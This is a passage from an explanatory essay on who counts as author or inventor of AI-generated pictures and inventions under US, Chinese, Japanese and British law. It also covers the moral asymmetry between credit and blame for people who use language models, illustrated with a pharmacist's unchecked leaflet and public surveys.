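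The American Office asks who determined the picture's details, while the Beijing court asked whether the picture reflects the user's taste and judgement. Allen would probably succeed under the Beijing test. Neither question is obviously the right one. The Beijing approach suits people who spend days refining a picture, but it comes close to rewarding effort and good ideas. The American approach keeps ideas free for everyone, but it treats careful and lazy users alike. Japan's official guidance falls between the two, listing both the content of the prompts and the number of attempts among the factors to consider.

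Later Chinese rulings have been stricter about proof. In 2025 the Beijing court refused to protect a picture of a cat pendant because the claimant couldn't produce records of how the picture had developed. A court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim over Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair for similar reasons. Under this approach, users must be able to show which choices were theirs.

### Inventions

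American patent law also requires a human inventor, as a federal appeals court held in 2022 in another of Thaler's cases. In its 2024 guidance on AI, the US Patent and Trademark Office borrowed a test for joint inventors, which required a person to have contributed significantly to the invention. The Office replaced that guidance in November 2025. It now treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, and requires a person to have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention as it will work in practice.

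Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and it returns a structure she had never thought of. When she typed the request, she knew what the molecule should do but hadn't conceived the molecule itself. It is less clear whether she conceives it when she reads the answer and understands why it would work, and calling the system an instrument doesn't settle that. Her claim to credit is much stronger if she then changes the structure to make it safe to swallow, because the altered molecule is at least partly her own idea.

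### If the user is not the author

It is tempting to reason from the Office's position to Thaler's:

1. Somebody must be the author of the cat picture.
2. The user isn't.
3. So the machine is.

The first step is false, since driftwood can look like a sculpture without having a sculptor. American courts have also rejected claims over photographs that a monkey took and over text that its publishers attributed to spiritual beings. A monkey is an agent on most philosophical accounts, and this one pressed the shutter and so made the photograph in an ordinary sense, but it still isn't the author. A machine could likewise be an agent without being an author, so showing that a user isn't the author doesn't establish whether the machine is an agent.

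A picture can therefore have no author in law, and then anyone may copy it. It is much less common for nobody to be legally responsible for a harm. If the cat picture contained a lie about a real politician, the person who published it could still have to pay damages. One reason for the difference is that someone has to bear the loss from an uncompensated harm, while the user of an unowned picture loses only the power to stop others from copying it. That may be a real loss to Allen, but it lets everyone else use the picture.

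A legislature can also give someone the rights to a work without pretending that they chose anything in it. A British statute of 1988 protects computer-generated works with no human author for fifty years, and it names as the author whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work. The statute was still in force when the U.S. Copyright Office described it in a January 2025 report. It resembles the UNCITRAL rule that attributes an automated order to the person using the system. The statute determines who owns the picture, but that person may not have decided anything about the hand.

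### Full blame and reduced credit

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued that people can be morally to blame for a bad result merely because they were careless, but deserve credit for a good one only if they put in effort, showed talent or gave something up. They concluded that because using a language model takes little effort or talent, users can deserve full blame when the text does harm but little credit when it does good.

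One worry is that if people mostly supervise systems that write reports, many good reports will be nobody's achievement, but the supervisors will still be blamed for bad ones. Scientific journals already tie credit to accountability. Porsdam Mann and colleagues discuss medical editors' guidelines that require an author to be accountable for the whole article. They think a language model can arguably meet two of the four criteria, by contributing to the analysis and drafting the text, but it can't be held accountable. They recommend acknowledging the model without listing it as an author, and they disclosed that they had used ChatGPT for brainstorming.

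Users who don't check a model's output can fairly be blamed when it is bad and given little credit when it is good, because credit and blame both depend on what the user did. Suppose a pharmacist has a language model write a leaflet about a blood-pressure drug and puts it on the counter unread. If the leaflet is excellent, she deserves little credit, because she did nothing to make it excellent. If it gives the wrong dose and a patient collapses, she deserves blame, because she should have read it. She was careless in both cases, and lucky in the first. Now suppose she checks every line and corrects two mistakes. She deserves credit for the corrections, and little or no blame if an error remains that no pharmacist could have caught.

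This argument defends the asymmetry as a principle, but people may still apply it badly. Researchers have since asked members of the public in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to assign credit or blame for text that someone produced with a standard language model, with one personalised on that person's earlier work, or with no AI. Participants generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model than to users of the standard one. The kind of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. These results are roughly what one would expect from the argument, since a personalised model draws on the user's earlier work, much as *Rose Enigma* retains its artist's drawing.

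British participants also blamed people more for a harmful text if those people had used any language model. This might be a prejudice against AI, or a reasonable belief that someone who relies on it has taken less care. People judge good and bad results differently even when no AI is involved. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. 82% of people said he had harmed the environment intentionally when the programme did harm, but only 23% said he had helped it intentionally when it did good.

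A better test for bias would keep the error in the leaflet the same and vary how carefully the pharmacist had checked it. If the manufacturer's instructions were wrong, and people blamed her just as much when she had compared every line with them, they would be blaming her for the result and not for anything she did.
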